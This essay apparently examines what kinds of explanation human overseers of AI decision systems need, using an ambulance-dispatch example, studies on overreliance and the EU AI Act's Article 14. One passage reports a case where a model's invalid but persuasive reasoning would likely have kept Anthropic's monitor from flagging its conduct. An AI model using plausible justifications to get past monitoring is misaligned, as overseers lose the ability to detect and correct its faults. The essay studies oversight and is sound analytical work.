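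Suspicion can also build over time. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study gradually lost trust when they repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and regained it after a run of good ones. This is sensible when a source has improved, but it works less well for a robot whose flaw appears only in unusual cases. Such a robot will give many good answers between failures, and each failure reduces trust only if someone notices it.

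### From persuasion to weaker oversight

A persuasive justification weakens oversight only if the overseer believes it and therefore checks less carefully. In the experiments, people often believed misleading explanations about headlines, geometry and a bail classifier. None of the experiments tested explanations of how a machine had resolved a norm conflict.

It is hard to predict whether people would do better with norms. Most people have views about who should come first in a hospital, so they may notice a bad rule more easily than a bad proof. But a flawed machine can cite a good rule that happens to fit its choice, as the nearest-first robot does, and people who agree with the rule may see no reason to ask whether the robot uses it.

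The claim that overseers would then check less is also an inference, though a natural one. The researchers measured belief, trust or agreement, not how many tests people ran or how many faults they missed. Their participants were also not responsible for the system. A professional overseer might routinely test every machine, however good its answers sounded, in which case the justification would do little damage.

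The closest evidence concerns a monitor, a program Anthropic uses to review a model's activity afterwards and flag misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded this monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Arnold and colleagues' warning gives reason to expect this failure, but Anthropic's conclusion is only about what one program would have done in one case. A human reading the same reasoning might have been equally convinced, or might have asked how the model knew that its target was simulated.

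## Which kind of account does human oversight need?

An overseer may have to accept or stop a machine's choice, correct its priorities, work out who is responsible for a mistake, or predict what the machine will do next. These tasks require different information, so a justification that is enough for one can be useless for another.

Suppose an ambulance service often has more callers than free ambulances. A program chooses who gets the next ambulance, and a dispatcher can overrule it. The service wants the program to help the person in most danger first and otherwise to take calls in the order they came in. One evening the program sends the only free ambulance to a man with chest pain, although a woman with a broken ankle called four minutes earlier.

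The dispatcher has a few seconds to accept or stop this choice. She needs to know about the chest pain and why it matters more than the queue. As long as she can check the facts herself, for instance by listening to the call, she doesn't need to know how the program reached its answer.

Correcting the program's priorities takes both kinds of account. Engineers who don't know which ranking produced a bad choice may change a setting that played no part in it. But engineers can't learn which ranking would be better from even a perfect description of the software.

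Assigning responsibility also requires both kinds of account. Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot might drop an object because it fumbled or because it mistakenly registered an instruction to let go. Similarly, an ambulance might go to the wrong caller because the manufacturer chose a bad ranking, the service entered the wrong settings or a caller exaggerated. A causal explanation can show which of these happened. To decide whether anyone deserves blame, people must also judge whether the choice was acceptable given what those involved knew.

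To predict the program's next choice, the overseer needs an accurate account of its priorities. A justification helps only if the program follows it.

| Task | Does it need a causal explanation? | Does it need a justification? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or stop one choice | Only if the overseer can't check the facts independently | Yes |
| Correct the priorities | Yes | Yes |
| Assign responsibility | Yes | Yes |
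| Predict the next case | Yes | Only if the machine follows it |

For most of these purposes, the causal explanation need only show which considerations made a difference and how the machine ranked them. It needn't describe every calculation.

### Trusting a machine without understanding it

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model they can't explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. That trust rests on clinical trials and on the regulators who approve drugs.

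They also think the available explanations are poor. LIME's simplified models are linear, and a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the tool may give different weights to the same factors for two loan applicants. Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation. If a true explanation is out of reach, people may be better off with an honest justification than with a false explanation. (They still favour simple models that people can read directly, where such models work well enough.)

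People would produce these justifications, rather than software, and they would look at results as well as principles. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but the hospital has reason to reconsider it if staff are missing signs of illness in black patients.

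Buijsman (2023) answers an earlier version of the drug argument in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. A drug doesn't decide anything, and the doctor who prescribes it can give reasons for doing so, such as its success in trials. The ambulance program makes decisions, as the doctor does, so we should compare it with her rather than with the drug.

### Does transparency add anything?

A more radical view is that transparency has no value of its own, because a good justification gives people everything they want from transparency. The best argument for this view concerns proxies, which are measurable facts that stand in for what matters. Suppose the ambulance program favours callers from one postcode, where people live an hour from the nearest hospital. A dispatcher who learned only that the program had used the postcode might suspect prejudice and overrule a good choice. If she learned about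 the distance instead, she could see why the choice was right.

On this view, people can also check fairness without knowing how the machine works. If the program's justification for helping one caller is chest pain, but it passes over another caller with the same pain, an auditor who compares the two justifications will notice the inconsistency. Any justification of a bad choice must also contain a false claim or a mistake in reasoning, which an expert may spot.

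These are good arguments about accepting or stopping a single choice, but they work less well for the other tasks. If a hospital opens in the distant postcode, its residents no longer need priority, but the program will keep favouring them. An engineer who knows that the program uses the postcode can foresee this, whereas one who has heard only about the distance will expect the program to adjust. A bad ranking can also produce good choices, and the justifications for those choices may contain no mistakes.

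### A good record and a new kind of case

Suppose the ambulance service spends a year using the program only for callers with chest pain. The program always sends the ambulance to the older caller. Doctors review 400 of its choices and find every one justifiable, because each time the older caller was also in more danger. The service then extends the program to all emergencies. A man of 80 with a broken wrist and a child with a severe allergic reaction call in the same minute, and the program sends the ambulance to the man.

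The doctors' review was good evidence about chest pain. If they picked the 400 choices at random, they could be 95 per cent confident that the program made an unjustifiable choice in fewer than about 0.75 per cent of such conflicts. A program that failed at that rate would get through 400 cases without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.0075)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But the calculation applies only to the kind of call the doctors sampled. They had no evidence about children with allergies.

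Defenders of justifiability can reasonably reply that a trial of a drug in adults doesn't establish that it is safe for babies, and that the institutions that make paracetamol trustworthy would have demanded a new trial before the service extended the program. Babic and colleagues also allow people to assess a decision-making process over time, and nobody would have approved a process that always puts the older caller first. An explanation of each choice might not have alerted the doctors either. Age is sensible to consider when someone has chest pain, so they might have read "the caller was older" 400 times without worrying.

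The reply is sound, but to reject the process, the doctors must know what it is, and they couldn't learn that from 400 good choices. They could find out without looking inside the program, by testing it on invented calls in which the younger person is in more danger. Finding that the program puts age above danger would give them a causal explanation, though not a detailed one. Overseers therefore need to know a model's priorities more than its inner workings.

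An example that Babic and colleagues use for another purpose supports this conclusion. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. For an overseer, however, understanding is useful because it lowers trust in a flawed algorithm. Few patients drive red sports cars, so someone who saw only the allocations could easily miss the flaw.

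### Answers that match the machine

Arnold and colleagues want a robot's answers to refer to norms, but only to norms that guide its choices. They illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with a flagpole. We can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't make the pole that tall. Similarly, the doctors could have predicted the ambulance program's choices from the danger to each caller, but age produced those choices.

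If engineers write a machine's rules in temporal logic, as Arnold and colleagues recommend, a reviewer can read the ranking before the machine makes any choices. The reviewer would see a rule that put age above danger, and could correct it, find out who wrote it and predict how it would affect the child. Arnold and colleagues add that such explanations don't excuse designers from responsibility, because they keep the norms traceable in the design.

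Accurate answers can also be useful immediately. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police. The buttons didn't call anyone, and the robot continued its patrol. If it had said it couldn't contact the police, this would not have justified its design, but the bystander would have known to get help elsewhere.

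This position applies only to machines that contain explicit norms. The service can't turn a neural network into such a machine by asking it to cite norms in its answers. And as the thieving shopping robot showed, an accurate report of a ranking doesn't make the ranking acceptable, so someone still has to justify it.

### Keeping some decisions away from opaque systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that certain decisions require an explanation, no matter who or what makes them. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Rejecting a loan application likewise requires an explanation because it can harm someone, while choosing a move in the board game Go does not. Robbins concludes that opaque machine-learning systems should not make decisions that require an explanation.

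He accepts that a system can be right for bad reasons. Suppose a chess player chooses a move because it makes the pieces look more balanced, and it happens to be the best move. The move was justified, but nobody should take the player's advice about the next one. Likewise, the ambulance program's 400 choices were good, but nobody should have relied on it for the next one.

Robbins also presents a dilemma for people who want opaque systems to explain themselves. To check an explanation, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But people who know that, he argues, can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

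Robbins doesn't object to opaque systems in supporting roles. One such system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks the system can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. He does mention that operators might come to rely on it to alert them and miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

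The dilemma is weak because it assumes that anyone who can check reasons can also write them down as rules. As Buijsman notes, we can tell whether someone drives well, and for good reasons, without being able to write full instructions for driving. A dispatcher can likewise see that the child should come before the man with the broken wrist, although she couldn't rank every pair of emergencies in advance. Babic and colleagues add that people may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores but still need software to find the combination that best identifies the most talented students.

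Robbins's argument regains some force, though, when norms conflict. The law school can check its formula against how well students do later, but no such result can show how much privacy a patient should give up for a little more safety, so people have to settle that by moral argument. If the ambulance service trains a network on old decisions, the network will probably learn to weigh the norms as past dispatchers did, whether or not anyone would defend that weighting.

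One solution is to divide the work between an opaque system and a short, readable rule. The system could estimate how likely each caller is to die without help, since the service can test those estimates against what happens to patients. The rule could then determine when that danger outweighs a caller's place in the queue. The dispatcher would know which norm was overridden and why, even without knowing how the system made its estimate.

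### Do explanations keep people alert?

All these proposals depend on people using the information well. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reviews experiments in which they often didn't, even when the AI system was more accurate than they were.

People sometimes rely too little on a system. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time. People who had this help were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent without it, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements.

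Knowing how reliable a system is doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Overseers may barely adjust to a system's reliability, which counts against the view that knowing its reliability and having a justification are enough.

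People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Those with an AI system that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. In another experiment, management consultants used GPT-4 for a business problem it handled badly, and their answers were 23 per cent worse than those of colleagues without it. The drop was 29 per cent for GPT-4 users who attended a brief training session on using it and 16 per cent for those who didn't, so the training seems to have made things worse.

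The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Buijsman finds that common kinds of explanation, such as scores for how much each factor mattered, have brought little or no improvement. But people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do, so these explanations probably failed to make it understandable. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), explanations that made the AI's answers easier to check reduced overreliance. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got answers alone relied on the chatbot more, and still did when it became less accurate.

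By contrast, in Danry and colleagues' experiment on news headlines, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. One likely reason for the difference is that people can check an explanation of a puzzle against the puzzle itself, whereas headline readers had little to check it against. If so, a dispatcher would benefit more from "chest pain outranked an earlier call" than from "patient safety comes first", because she can listen to the call and look up the ranking. However, none of these experiments involved a norm conflict, so this is only a reasonable guess.

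### What a useful record would contain

If a justification and a causal explanation do different jobs, a machine's records should label them separately. They should also state which norm the machine sacrificed and which ranking decided the matter. For the call about the child, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Choice | Send the only free ambulance to a man of 80 with a broken wrist |
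| Norm sacrificed | Help the person in most danger first (a child with a severe allergic reaction) |
| Ranking that decided the choice | Older callers come before younger ones, whatever the danger |
| Evidence for that ranking | Tests with 50 invented calls |
| Justification offered | Older people are more likely to die while they wait |
| Acceptable? | No, according to the duty doctor |

A dispatcher who read only the justification would see a respectable generalisation about older people. That generalisation is obviously inadequate when compared with the norm that the program sacrificed.

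A label doesn't make an entry true. Software can fill in the ranking directly from a readable planner, but engineers have to test a neural network to establish its ranking. A language model's stated reasons belong under "justification offered" until tests confirm that they shaped the choice.

Someone other than the machine should fill in the last entry. The value-driven agent's choices always counted as justified because the agent's own principle set the standard. Babic and colleagues doubt that software should make this judgment at all. The facts a model learns from can't determine which ethical principle should take priority, and even a unanimous population can be wrong, for example about slavery.

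The human judge should also form an opinion before reading the machine's justification. Buijsman describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and an AI system assessed each patient independently, and the patient had further tests if either assessment suggested cancer. The AI system's assessment could not lead the radiologist to dismiss a suspicion. A doctor reviewing the ambulance program could similarly rank the callers before looking at what the program did. This would catch the mistake about the child, but not the bad ranking behind the 400 good choices, because the doctor would have made the same choices. The service would still need invented calls to find the bad ranking.

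Many choices leave no time for a second opinion. Buijsman describes an insurance company where software pays the straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help. An ambulance service could let its program handle calls when one person is clearly in more danger and give the less clear cases to a dispatcher. But it could not use the program's own ranking to decide which cases are unclear, because the child's call would then never reach the dispatcher.

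### What Article 14 requires

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, designers of high-risk systems must make it possible for people to oversee the systems while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

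These provisions deal most directly with accepting or stopping a single choice. The duty to make limitations understandable should also help with prediction, because a dispatcher would need to know that the manufacturer had tested the program only on chest pain. But Article 14 doesn't require a justification of the program's ranking or give the dispatcher the power to change it.

It also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems and not adequately addressing the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The recruiters' experience supports this concern, since they put in less effort when their system was more accurate, and a warning about bias might not have changed that.

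An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed Article 14 and other requirements to December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the oversight duties themselves unchanged. Annex III includes software that prioritizes ambulance dispatch, so the December 2027 date would apply to a new dispatch program. A public ambulance service that was already using one would normally have until August 2030.
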